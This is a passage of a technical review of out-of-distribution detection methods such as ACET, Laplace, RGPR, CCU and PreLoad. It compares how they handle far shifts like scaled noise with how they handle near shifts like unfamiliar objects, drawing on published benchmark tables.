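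For Laplace, the probit formula slightly changes the value of the limit. In the example with variance $a^2$, the formula gives 0.96, while exact averaging gives 0.977, the probability that a Gaussian with mean $2a$ and standard deviation $a$ is positive. The limit is still below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues also proved that if the feature network has no offsets, confidence at finite distances never exceeds its limit once the factor is large enough.

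### Scaled noise and clipped noise

In 2018, Hein and colleagues measured how far an input must be scaled before image classifiers become overconfident. They took images of uniform random pixels and looked for the smallest scaling factor of at least 1 that gave 99.9% confidence. The table shows the median factor over 10,000 trials. They then projected each scaled image back into the box of valid pixel values, which turns every value above 1 into 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

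| Training data | Median factor, standard | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after projection, standard | Overconfident after projection, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The standard networks became overconfident well short of the infinite limit. For MNIST, making the noise 1.5 times brighter was typically enough. This supports taking asymptotic overconfidence seriously, because the effect that the theorem describes in the limit appears just outside the range of valid images.

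The results after projection are more relevant to cameras, because projected images are valid images. At a factor of 8.1, any pixel value above 0.12 is set to full brightness. A typical projected CIFAR-10 image therefore has about 88% of its values at the maximum and looks like a white picture with coloured specks. An overexposed photograph might look somewhat similar, though overexposure would leave large smooth areas instead of specks.

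However, the theorem doesn't explain why the networks are so confident on the projected images. Projection changes the direction of the input as well as its length, and the result may not lie in an outer region. The ACET results also show that the scaling factor is a poor guide to behaviour on valid images. On CIFAR-100, ACET left the median factor at 9.9 but reduced the share of overconfident projected images from 99.8% to zero. On SVHN, it raised the factor, but about half of the projected images were still overconfident.

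ACET's result on MNIST is weaker evidence than it looks. After multiplication by $3 \times 10^{15}$, nearly every pixel value exceeds 1, so projection produces a plain white image. Since this factor was the median, at least half of the 10,000 trials tested essentially the same image. The size of the factor does show that training can push asymptotic overconfidence far beyond any realistic input.

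### What a guarantee can do for valid images

The theorem about RGPR is of little use inside the pixel box. Suppose again that pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and are then centred on zero. The kernel on the inputs adds the most variance when every pixel is fully on or fully off, but even then it adds only four to eight times as much as it does for an average photograph, depending on how the pixel values are distributed. As with near shifts, changing $\sigma^2$ doesn't help, so the added variance cannot be both negligible for ordinary photographs and overwhelming for extreme ones.

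CCU can guarantee low confidence on some valid images because Meinke and Hein divided the distance in each direction by how much the training images vary in that direction, instead of using ordinary pixel distance. To keep the result finite, they set a minimum variance of one millionth of the largest, so a step in the least variable direction can count up to 1,000 times as much as an equally long step in the most variable one.

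Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the differences between them vary much less than in random noise. If photographs have a variance of 0.0001 in the direction of one such difference and uniform noise has its usual 1/12, a typical noise image lies about 29 of the photographs' standard deviations from their mean in that direction. So a noise image can be very far from photographs by CCU's distance, even if in pixel units it is about as far from a photograph as another photograph is.

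This makes CCU's certificates relevant to a camera that produces static, but they don't help with a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, because it has much the same pixel statistics as the training images. Meinke and colleagues say that CCU gives no guarantee for inputs close to the training data, since Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough to model complex image classes. The theorem's explicit distance therefore shows where the guarantee begins, but it doesn't solve the problem of near shifts.

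### Records and sensors without a natural limit

Laboratory values have no fixed maximum like a pixel's full brightness, and often only one value in a record is abnormal. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proved a version of the ReLU theorem for a single growing feature, before Hoffmann and Klein extended the theorem to inputs in which only some coordinates grow. Confidence tends to 1 as the feature grows if its slopes in the final region are nonzero and different for every class. The proof also requires the slopes for the other features to be nonzero.

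Ulmer and Cinà extended the analysis to ensembles and other methods that combine several ReLU networks. Without requiring different slopes, they showed that four common measures settle at fixed values: the highest probability, the variance of the predictions, the entropy of their average, and the mutual information, which is the disagreement measure that Mukhoti and colleagues used. They conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs.

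This conclusion is stronger than the theorem, because a fixed value need not indicate high confidence. In an ensemble of five two-class networks that each become certain far from the data, confidence is 1 and mutual information is 0 if all five choose the same class. If they split three to two, confidence is only 0.6 and mutual information is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69. The theorem allows both outcomes, and a detector would easily flag the second. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the fixed value depends on the diversity of the networks.

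Tests on medical records suggest that the predictions of an ordinary ensemble's members don't differ enough. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. They used two American databases, MIMIC-III with 21,139 stays and eICU with 38,072. They computed 588 features per stay from 14 clinical measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose.

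They imitated corrupted data by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set, and repeated this for 100 different features. A useful uncertainty measure would separate the corrupted records from the originals more easily as the factor grew. For most methods, the AUROC instead fell well below chance. The exceptions were two models of the data's distribution, an ensemble whose training encourages diversity, and a Bayesian network that performed poorly on the medical task itself.

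So one very large value can cause the failure that the ReLU theorem describes, even when 587 other features are normal. Ulmer and colleagues also tested more realistic changes by leaving out groups of patients during training and using them as OOD data. The groups differed in age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. Every method, including the distribution models that had coped with extreme values, failed on every MIMIC-III group except newborns. The methods detected emergency admissions hardly better than guessing would, even though the models predicted deaths much less well for these patients, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 against about 0.85 for the general patient population.

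Asymptotic guarantees might help with the corrupted values, but they don't cover the undetected patient groups, which are near shifts. The study did not include Laplace, RGPR or CCU, so its results don't show whether these methods would have caught the corruption. A rough calculation suggests that RGPR would respond mainly to gross errors, because it averages over all features. With 588 standardised features, one value 10 standard deviations from the mean adds a variance of only $0.57\sigma^2$. If body temperature has a standard deviation of 1°C, a temperature of 37°C recorded as 370 lies about 333 standard deviations from the mean and adds about $21{,}000\sigma^2$.

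A simple range check can reject a temperature of 370°C without a Bayesian network. Range checks are a serious alternative to asymptotic guarantees wherever impossible values are easy to define. They work less well for values that are unusual but legitimate. For example, a date ten years after the training data is a valid input to Hoffmann and Klein's classifier, and a doctor may still want a prediction for it, with suitably low confidence.

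Categorical features need a different treatment because scaling a blood group or a diagnosis code has no meaning. Ulmer and Cinà note that arguments about limits cannot be used for such features.

### Feature size and layer normalisation

An unfamiliar photograph can't have extreme pixel values, but it could still produce extreme features inside the network, so the asymptotic methods could affect predictions under near shifts. PreLoad's extra logit grows with the squares of the features, and Laplace's variance grows as a given feature vector is scaled up. Both could flag a new object if it produced larger features than the training classes do.

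If new objects produce smaller features instead, the mechanism does not help. In the worked example, $a$ can be read as the size of the features. At $a = 0.5$, an ordinary network with a logit gap of 1 has a confidence of 0.73, and the version with quadratic and cubic variance has 0.72. Confidence is low in both cases because the gap is small, and the extra uncertainty has almost no effect. Similarly, the squared term in PreLoad nearly vanishes when the features are small, which leaves the extra class with only a constant logit, much the same as a plain None class would have.

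One reason to expect small features is the drift towards a constant prediction that Kang and colleagues observed, which would occur if the features shrank and left only the offsets of the last layer. But the drift could have other causes, and a new object may well produce large features in one network and small ones in another. The main results for PreLoad give detection rates, not feature sizes, so they don't show which case is more common. Recording a network's feature sizes on familiar and unfamiliar images would be an easy way to find out which case applies to it.

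Layer normalisation prevents features from growing at all. It takes the $d$ features $h_1, \dots, h_d$ of a single input and replaces each with

$$\hat{h}_j = \frac{h_j - \bar{h}}{\sqrt{\text{var}(h) + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is their mean, $\text{var}(h)$ is their variance and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. The squares of the new features add up to at most $d$, however large the original ones were. Layers usually multiply and shift the result by learned constants, but these are fixed after training. The logits therefore stay bounded, as do the gaps between them. Rashid and colleagues point out that confidence can tend to 1 only if a logit gap grows without limit, so such a network cannot have this form of asymptotic overconfidence.

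The bound can still be very loose. With 512 features and two classes whose weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1, the gap can reach $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6, which puts confidence within one billionth of 1. Like the Laplace theorem, layer normalisation rules out a limit of exactly 1 but still allows one that is practically 1.

Normalisation also doesn't make the network less certain about scaled inputs. Suppose three features equal $4\alpha$, $2\alpha$ and 0. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, normalisation turns them into 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for every positive $\alpha$. If the network is confident that the original photograph shows a ship, it is just as confident at 100 times the brightness, where RGPR and CCU are designed to give uniform confidence. Many transformers normalise their features just before the output layer, so the original theorem gives no reason to add an asymptotic fix to them.

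### How to decide for a particular system

An engineer can check whether an asymptotic guarantee matters by comparing the scaling factor at which it takes effect with those that occur in use. In the worked example with cubic variance, a system that rejects predictions below 0.8 confidence would still accept the input after it was scaled by up to about 430. The guarantee would therefore never cause a rejection if faulty sensors multiply readings by at most 50, but it would cause one if a unit error multiplied them by 1,000, because confidence falls to 0.72 at that scale.

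The relevant data are inputs from normal use and from known faults, recorded before any cleaning. An engineer would have to replay them through the whole system, including its range checks, because the classifier's guarantee doesn't matter for values that an earlier check rejects. Scaling features one at a time matters as much as scaling them all together, since a single broken sensor corrupts only its own readings. The test should also cover intermediate scaling factors, because confidence may peak there.

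If a classifier accepts only valid images, its pixel values are bounded by definition, so no experiment is needed to show this. The useful tests use images that a faulty camera could produce and images of unfamiliar objects, whose features may or may not be unusually large. If those features are no larger than those of familiar objects, a fix's behavior at infinity cannot explain any improvement in detecting unfamiliar objects.

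## Whether far-from-data fixes improve results on near shifts

A guarantee far from the data would be more useful if it also made a classifier better at spotting unfamiliar objects. The papers that introduced ACET, last-layer Laplace, RGPR, CCU and PreLoad report tests on both photographs and noise, mostly with gains on both. But the gains come largely from noise and from images that look very different from the training data. When a CIFAR-10 classifier has to detect CIFAR-100 objects, none of the five fixes raises AUROC by more than 0.01 over an otherwise similar model, and some lower it.

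### ACET: training on noise images

In their 2018 experiments with ACET, Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with labelled images $x$ and half with noise images $Z$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\max_{\|u - Z\|_\infty \leq 0.3}\; \max_{k}\, \log p_k(u)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second is the log of the highest confidence the network gives to any image $u$ whose pixel values all lie within 0.3 of those of the noise image. This second term is lowest when the network gives every class equal confidence on every such image. Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so ACET approximates it with 40 steps of gradient ascent.

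A simpler version, called CEDA, skips the search and lowers confidence only on the noise images themselves. On CIFAR-10, both versions separated fresh noise from photographs perfectly. Hein and colleagues then ran a 200-step search around each noise image for the image on which the network was most confident. CEDA's AUROC on these images was 0.032 and ACET's was 0.999, so ACET's search during training had lowered confidence over a much larger region. The larger region made almost no difference on the unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-100, where CEDA scored 0.850 and ACET 0.852, against 0.856 for a standard network.

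The table shows how ACET changed AUROC for three classifiers. The LSUN photographs show only classrooms, and the ImageNet subset leaves out classes similar to those of CIFAR-10.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier | SVHN classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 0.827 → 1.000 | 0.672 → 1.000 | 0.943 → 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.850 → 0.981 | 0.710 → 0.912 | – |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.872 → 0.858 | 0.690 → 0.698 | 0.945 → 0.997 |
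| ImageNet subset | 0.858 → 0.859 | 0.744 → 0.752 | 0.939 → 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.718 → 0.720 | 0.938 → 0.973 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 → 0.852 | – | 0.935 → 0.971 |

The two object classifiers improved a great deal on house numbers but hardly at all on other objects and scenes. The house-number classifier improved on every test set, all of which are far shifts for it. Hein and colleagues noticed this pattern and wrote that confidence is harder to reduce on related tasks, where the images have a more similar structure.

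The result on house numbers is the best evidence that training on noise can help with natural images. On these photographs, which were not used in training, the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR@95 fell from 78.3% to 11.8%. One possible reason is that small crops of house numbers are often blurry, with soft edges and few colours, so they may resemble smoothed noise more than a photograph of a truck does.

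A later experiment partly supports this explanation. In 2019, Meinke and Hein trained ACET on images of random pixels instead of smoothed noise. Their CIFAR-10 classifier detected random pixels perfectly, but its AUROC was lower than their standard network's on house numbers (0.828 compared with 0.958) and on smoothed noise (0.912 compared with 0.965). But the same training raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on house numbers from 0.788 to 0.846, so resemblance to the training noise can't be the whole explanation. Both classifiers got slightly worse on CIFAR objects, classrooms and the ImageNet subset.

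The two standard networks are both ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but the 2018 network had a test error of 8.9% and an AUROC of 0.850 on house numbers, while the 2019 network had a test error of 5.6% and an AUROC of 0.958. Ordinary training choices therefore made nearly as much difference on this test set as ACET did.

### Last-layer Laplace and RGPR on photographs

In the 2020 tests of last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.109 to 1.000 on scaled noise, but only from 0.919 to 0.927 on LSUN and from 0.958 to 0.964 on house numbers. The gains on natural images did not require success on scaled noise. The method's largest gain on natural test images came with MNIST digits, from 0.892 to 0.920 on handwritten letters, even though its AUROC on scaled noise was still only 0.096 there. An all-layer Laplace approximation handled the scaled noise well (0.973) but scored 0.896 on the letters.

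The extended version of RGPR, which adds variance according to the network's hidden features as well as the input's pixels, should do better on near shifts. Kristiadi and colleagues applied it to a last-layer Laplace network in 2020 and measured the following AUROCs for CIFAR-10. "Clothing" means greyscale pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset.

| Test images | Standard | Last-layer Laplace | RGPR, tuned on held-out images | RGPR, tuned with noise | Deep ensemble |
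|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.901 |
| LSUN | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| SVHN | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Clothing | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.940 |
| Random noise | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.928 |

The deep ensemble, which has no asymptotic guarantee, was the best at detecting CIFAR-100 objects and the worst at detecting noise. RGPR tuned on held-out images performed almost the same as the Laplace network it started from.

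The tuned kernel scales explain why. For CIFAR-10 they add up to about 0.0095. If every pixel and every hidden feature of an image lay two standard deviations from its mean, RGPR would add a variance of $0.0095 \times 2^3 / 3$, or 0.025, to each logit. The corresponding standard deviation, 0.16, is too small to change many predictions. The cubic kernel has an effect only when pixel or feature values are very unusual, and an unfamiliar object photographed in a familiar style may not produce such values.

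Tuning with noise makes the scales larger. On CIFAR-100 objects, it lowered AUROC from the Laplace network's 0.880 to 0.870 but improved FPR@95 from 58.2% to 54.7%. The added variance helped at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and hurt at others, so whether the tuning is an improvement depends on where a user sets the threshold.

The same change lowered average confidence on CIFAR-100 objects from 66.0% to 55.6%, but it also lowered confidence on the real test photographs, from 93.4% to 85.9%. A detector has to tell the two groups apart, so the drop on CIFAR-100 alone doesn't show that detection improved.

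### Corrupted photographs

The fixes might also help on covariate shifts such as fog and blur. Kristiadi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on corrupted versions of the test photographs and averaged the results over all types and strengths of corruption. They measured log-loss, where lower is better. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

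Last-layer Laplace lowered the log-loss from 1.066 to 0.872, and RGPR lowered it further to 0.870, or 0.869 when tuned with noise. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct label rose from 34.4% to 41.8% with Laplace and to 41.9% with either version of RGPR. Accuracy stayed at about 74% throughout.

Even the Laplace gain has little to do with behaviour far from the data. Temperature scaling, which does nothing to prevent asymptotic overconfidence, reached 0.914 on the same images. It achieved 0.152 of Laplace's 0.194 gain just by making the network less confident overall. The deep ensemble reached 0.909, close to Laplace, and was slightly more accurate.

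The results for PreLoad are mixed. In 2024, Rashid and colleagues measured calibration on increasingly rotated MNIST digits and increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. A fine-tuned PreLoad network had the lowest calibration error on digits rotated by more than 30 degrees. Networks trained with Outlier Exposure did best on the corrupted photographs, even though these networks become fully confident on scaled noise.

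### How averages hide the source of a gain

Papers on OOD detection often average results over several test sets, which can make a large improvement on noise look like a general one. For the MNIST classifier, adding RGPR to last-layer Laplace lowered the average FPR@95 over five test sets from 29.8% to 4.7%. Most of the drop came from random noise, where FPR@95 fell from 99.7% to zero. On handwritten letters, the images most like digits, it fell only from 23.3% to 21.9%.

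These averages come from the detailed results. Kristiadi and colleagues' summary table lists 24.8% and 3.9% for MNIST, which are the sums over the five test sets divided by six instead of five. Its averages for the other classifiers don't match the detailed results either.

The next table breaks down RGPR's gains over last-layer Laplace for all four classifiers. Each number is the reduction in FPR@95, in percentage points, summed over the relevant test sets. Dividing the total by five gives the reduction in average FPR@95.

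| Classifier | RGPR tuned on | Total | Random noise | Clothing | Three other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | held-out images | 125.3 | 99.7 | 17.8 | 7.8 |
| MNIST | held-out images and noise | 127.2 | 99.7 | 19.1 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | held-out images | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | held-out images and noise | 28.5 | 1.1 | 18.3 | 9.1 |
| SVHN | held-out images | 11.0 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
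| SVHN | held-out images and noise | 36.2 | 8.4 | 21.5 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | held-out images | 21.6 | 23.0 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | held-out images and noise | 31.6 | 17.4 | 19.9 | −5.7 |

In seven of the eight rows, noise and clothing together account for more than two thirds of the total, and in the eighth almost nothing changed. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, RGPR tuned with noise was worse than plain Laplace on all three sets of colour photographs (CIFAR-10, LSUN and SVHN), yet its average improved by more than six points.

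The clothing pictures may benefit for much the same reason as the noise. Tuning with noise sharply increases the weight RGPR gives to raw pixels. The clothing pictures are greyscale and much of each one is solid black, so their raw pixels are extreme compared with those of colour photographs.

There is only weak evidence that tuning with natural photographs helps more with near shifts, though it should. Replacing noise with ImageNet photographs lowered the published average FPR@95 from 9.6% to 7.3% for SVHN and from 63.0% to 61.0% for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 it raised the average from 24.2% to 39.5%, slightly above the standard network's 38.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues don't break these averages down by test set, so it's unclear which ones got worse.

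The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Rashid and colleagues averaged results over six test sets, two of which contain noise images. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, PreLoad's average FPR@95 was 25.9%, compared with 27.5% for a plain None class, which has no guarantee. PreLoad's lead comes from smoothed noise, where it accepted 24.2% of the images and the None class accepted 44.1%. The None class did better on the four sets without noise images, averaging 30.2% compared with PreLoad's 32.8%. On CIFAR-10 objects, the nearest shift, PreLoad accepted 80.5% and the None class 79.4%, so neither improved on the standard network's 79.2%.

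A fine-tuned version of PreLoad also appeared to beat energy fine-tuning, a method that trains a score computed from all the logits to differ between familiar images and outliers. Their averages on CIFAR-10 were 12.0% and 15.6%, but without the two noise sets they were nearly equal, at 13.1% and 13.3%. Most of the original difference came from random noise, on which the energy method had an average of 19.8% and an error bar of 19.6, which could mean that one of its five training runs accepted nearly all the noise and the other four none.

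### Near and far detection as separate abilities

In the CIFAR-10 results of Rashid and colleagues, methods tested on the same architecture show every combination of good and bad performance on far and near shifts. These results make it hard to argue that the two abilities usually go together. The earlier comparisons left that possibility open because none of them changes only the distance of the test images.

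One of these methods, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features of an unchanged standard network and uses the density of a new image's features as its score. An input scaled by 10,000 produces enormous features, which have almost no density under any Gaussian. The table gives FPR@95, and its natural images are SVHN, LSUN classrooms, CIFAR-100 and clothing.

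| Method | Scaled noise | CIFAR-100 | All four natural sets | Two noise sets | Average over six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100.0% | 58.8% | 47.5% | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| DDU | 0.0% | 71.0% | 54.0% | 6.2% | 38.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| None class | 20.0% | 26.5% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 1.8% | 6.0% |

DDU was perfect on scaled noise but worse than the standard network on natural images, so its better average over the six sets comes entirely from noise. Outlier Exposure accepted all the scaled noise but far fewer unfamiliar objects. PreLoad did well on both. The None class, which has no guarantee, matched PreLoad on natural images.

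PreLoad and the None class both outperform Outlier Exposure, but that isn't evidence for a far-away fix either. Both use the probability of the extra class as their score, while Outlier Exposure uses the confidence in the known classes. Rashid and colleagues suggest that this is why methods with an extra class tend to detect OOD inputs better. Only comparing PreLoad with the None class shows what the squared logit adds. Near the data, it has no measurable benefit on CIFAR-10 and seems to have done some harm on MNIST, where PreLoad accepted 29.7% of handwritten letters and the None class only 17.0%.

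DDU's results on MNIST also show that a method can reject every input outside the pixel range and still accept most noise images within it. DDU rejected all the scaled noise, but accepted 81.3% of random-pixel images and 97.5% of smoothed noise images. It accepted only 18.5% of the letters, compared with 32.1% for the standard network.

CCU and Outlier Exposure can be compared in a similar way, because Meinke and Hein trained both on the same source of natural outliers. CCU adds the Gaussian densities that make its guarantee possible. The table shows AUROC for Outlier Exposure, then for CCU.

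| Test images | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.988 → 1.000 | 0.991 → 1.000 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.973 → 0.970 | 0.869 → 0.946 |
| SVHN | 0.988 → 0.982 | 0.935 → 0.942 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.986 → 0.982 | 0.954 → 0.959 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.947 → 0.933 | 0.838 → 0.814 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 0.953 → 0.942 | 0.816 → 0.802 |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, CCU raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 objects, a near shift, from the standard network's 0.873 to 0.942. Outlier Exposure reached 0.953, so the natural outliers can account for all of this gain. CCU's clearest advantages over Outlier Exposure are on noise. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, it was also slightly better on house numbers and classrooms, but worse on photographs of other objects.

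The differences are small. Meinke and Hein present CCU as a way to add guarantees without losing much detection performance, and these results support that, but not the stronger idea that a guarantee far from the data improves detection near it.

ACET shows that a fix for overconfidence far from the data can cancel the benefit of training on good outliers. The version that Meinke and Hein trained on natural photographs withstood their worst-case search around noise nearly as well as CCU did. Yet for both CIFAR classifiers, ACET scored below the standard network on all four natural test sets, while Outlier Exposure scored above the standard network on all four.

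The search for a worst case may be the cause. Hein and colleagues warned that if the outliers overlap with the training distribution, the search can end on an image from that distribution, and training would then lower confidence on familiar images. They considered this very unlikely for noise, but it is much more plausible for natural photographs, some of which already resemble the training classes.

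### Cases where the fixes did help

RGPR has its strongest results with MNIST digits. Adding it to last-layer Laplace lowered FPR@95 from 6.3% to 0.4% on handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and from 19.1% to 1.3% on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST). When the tuning data included noise, both rates fell to zero. Neither test set is trivial, since the Japanese characters have the same format as the digits and also consist of pen strokes, and the first version of *OpenOOD* counted Fashion-MNIST as a near shift from MNIST.

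The gain comes from applying the kernel to the network's features, as the extended version was designed to do. Tuning on held-out images gave the kernel on the pixels a scale of only about 0.00000003, too small to explain the gain, while the last hidden layer had a scale of 0.0024, far larger than any other layer's. A cubic kernel can therefore help near the data, but the theorem about scaled inputs relies on the kernel on the pixels, which contributed almost nothing here.

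Some features must have taken extremely unusual values. For the last layer to add a variance of just 10 to each logit, the standardised features would need an average cube of about 12,800, as if all of them lay 23 standard deviations from their means. Perhaps some features hardly vary across digits, so even a moderate response to a Japanese character would be dozens of standard deviations from the mean. Average confidence on these characters fell from 52.7% to 17.1%. On noise and greyscale photographs it fell to 15.1%, exactly the value expected from averaging 100 samples when only random variation determines the winning class.

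Handwritten letters are closer to digits, and RGPR barely improved results on them. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the letters O, I, L, S and Z can look like 0, 1, 5 and 2. A classifier that accepted every image of these five letters but no others would accept about 19% of a balanced set of 26 letters, and RGPR accepted 21.9%. ACET improved a little more on letters in 2018, from 37.4% to 31.3%, but it started from a much worse rate.

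Kristiadi and colleagues also found that RGPR consistently improved on last-layer Laplace when they rotated the digits. It had more effect on this covariate shift than on corrupted photographs. DDU did badly on CIFAR-10 but performed very well when Rashid and colleagues trained it on clothing. It accepted only 0.6% of digits and 0.4% of Japanese characters, while the standard network accepted about three quarters of both.

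The successes with digits and clothing all involve small greyscale images with a plain background, and they depend on how far the new images move a particular network's features from their usual values. DDU also helped a house-number classifier reject colour photographs. With DDU, the classifier accepted 8.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 2.5% of classrooms, while the standard network accepted 20.2% and 24.8%. But objects and classrooms are far shifts for that classifier. With the two CIFAR classifiers, DDU did worse than the standard network on every set of colour photographs, and RGPR made little difference. On CIFAR-100 objects, DDU lowered the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.900 to 0.807, even though it used the same trained network and rejected every scaled noise image.

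## What independent benchmarks show about near and far performance

Most of the comparisons in the last section come from researchers testing their own methods. Independent benchmarks run many detectors on the same networks and test sets, so they test more fairly whether success on far data predicts success on near data. But their "far" sets contain only valid images, so they provide little direct evidence about scaled inputs.

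The benchmarks also cover few of the asymptotic fixes. Neither the main results of *OpenOOD v1.5* nor the comparison of 21 detectors in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) includes last-layer Laplace, RGPR, CCU, PreLoad or SNGP, a network designed to become less certain as inputs move away from the training data.

Of the methods in these benchmarks, Mahalanobis distance is the most similar to DDU. Both should reject inputs that are scaled up far enough, provided the network's features keep growing with the input. The benchmark results for Mahalanobis distance therefore give some idea of how a detector that is reliable on such inputs performs on real images.

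### Rankings in OpenOOD v1.5

In their 2024 results, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. For CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the scores. For ImageNet-1K, they used one pretrained ResNet-50 and 19 of the detectors. They tuned the detectors on validation images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets, whereas several earlier papers had tuned on the test images.

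The table gives AUROC for seven of the detectors, with ranks in brackets. "Largest logit" is the highest logit before softmax. Nearest neighbours uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training image in feature space. ViM adds a logit for an imaginary extra class. This logit is larger when more of the feature vector lies outside the training data's main directions of variation. ASH removes the smaller feature values and rescales the rest before computing a score from the logits.

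| Detector | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.803 (5) | 0.778 (12) | 0.760 (7) | 0.852 (15) |
| Largest logit | 0.811 (1) | 0.797 (8) | 0.765 (6) | 0.896 (8) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.587 (18) | 0.694 (16) | 0.554 (17) | 0.743 (17) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.802 (7) | 0.829 (1) | 0.770 (4) | 0.864 (14) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.802 (6) | 0.824 (2) | 0.711 (15) | 0.902 (7) |
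| ViM | 0.750 (14) | 0.817 (3) | 0.721 (14) | 0.927 (3) |
| ASH | 0.782 (11) | 0.806 (4) | 0.782 (1) | 0.957 (1) |

Mahalanobis distance did better on far sets than on near ones, but it was among the worst detectors on both. ViM came third on both far groups and fourteenth on both near groups. Plain confidence ranked higher on the near groups than on the far ones.

Rank correlation measures how well the near and far rankings agree, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. Across all the detectors it is 0.64 on CIFAR-100 and 0.42 on ImageNet, which fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that near and far scores tend to rise together. But almost all of this agreement comes from the weakest detectors. The same six detectors rank last in both the near and far rankings on CIFAR-100, and the same four rank last in both on ImageNet. Without them, the correlation drops to 0.01 on CIFAR-100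 and −0.17 on ImageNet. A far score therefore helps rule out bad detectors but doesn't help in choosing among the better ones.

On CIFAR-100, nine of the 20 detectors had a higher AUROC on near images than on far ones. On ImageNet, every detector did better on the far sets, but Zhang and colleagues had sorted the sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them.

Methods that change training can also improve one kind of detection much more than the other. Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with Outlier Exposure, using images from 597 other classes as outliers. This gave the highest near AUROC of any method, 0.883, but the far AUROC was only 0.814, below that of several detectors that use no outliers. They point out that the outliers resemble TinyImageNet, one of the two near test sets. Another method, which trains the network to predict both what an image shows and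 how it has been rotated, had the highest far AUROC, 0.884, but its near AUROC, 0.764, was lower than plain confidence achieved.

On ImageNet, the best near result came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly distorted copies of each image. AugMix raised the near AUROC of ASH from 0.782 to 0.822 but its far AUROC only from 0.957 to 0.961. The far AUROC was already so high that an equal gain would have made it nearly perfect.

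A more recent method shows a similar imbalance on CIFAR-100, this time in favour of far data. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the nearest-neighbour detector by storing the features of suspicious images during testing and comparing later images with them. In the paper's own tests on the *OpenOOD* sets, far AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.936 and near AUROC from 0.802 to 0.821. One plausible reason is that a few stored images of house numbers make the next one easy to recognise, while images of unfamiliar objects have less in common with each other. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, however, the near score rose more than the far score, by 0.042 compared with 0.023.

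### Why feature distance and logits disagree

A small example shows how rankings can reverse. Suppose a two-class network has two features. The class feature averages 3 for one class and −3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The style feature averages 0 for both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last layer gives the style feature zero weight, and the logit gap is twice the class feature.

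The relative Mahalanobis detector takes the squared distance to the nearest class and subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. Here that Gaussian has a variance of 10 for the class feature and 0.25 for style.

| Image | Class feature | Style feature | Confidence | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known object, usual style | 3 | 0 | 0.998 | 0 | −0.9 |
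| Known object, unusual style | 3 | 1.5 | 0.998 | 9 | −0.9 |
| New object, usual style | 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 6.25 | 6.2 |
| Digit | 3 | 5 | 0.998 | 100 | −0.9 |

Confidence detects the new object, which falls between the two classes, but misses the digit because the last layer does not use the one feature that makes the digit unusual. Mahalanobis distance easily detects the digit, but it does badly on the near test because it ranks the new object as less anomalous than a known object in an unusual style.

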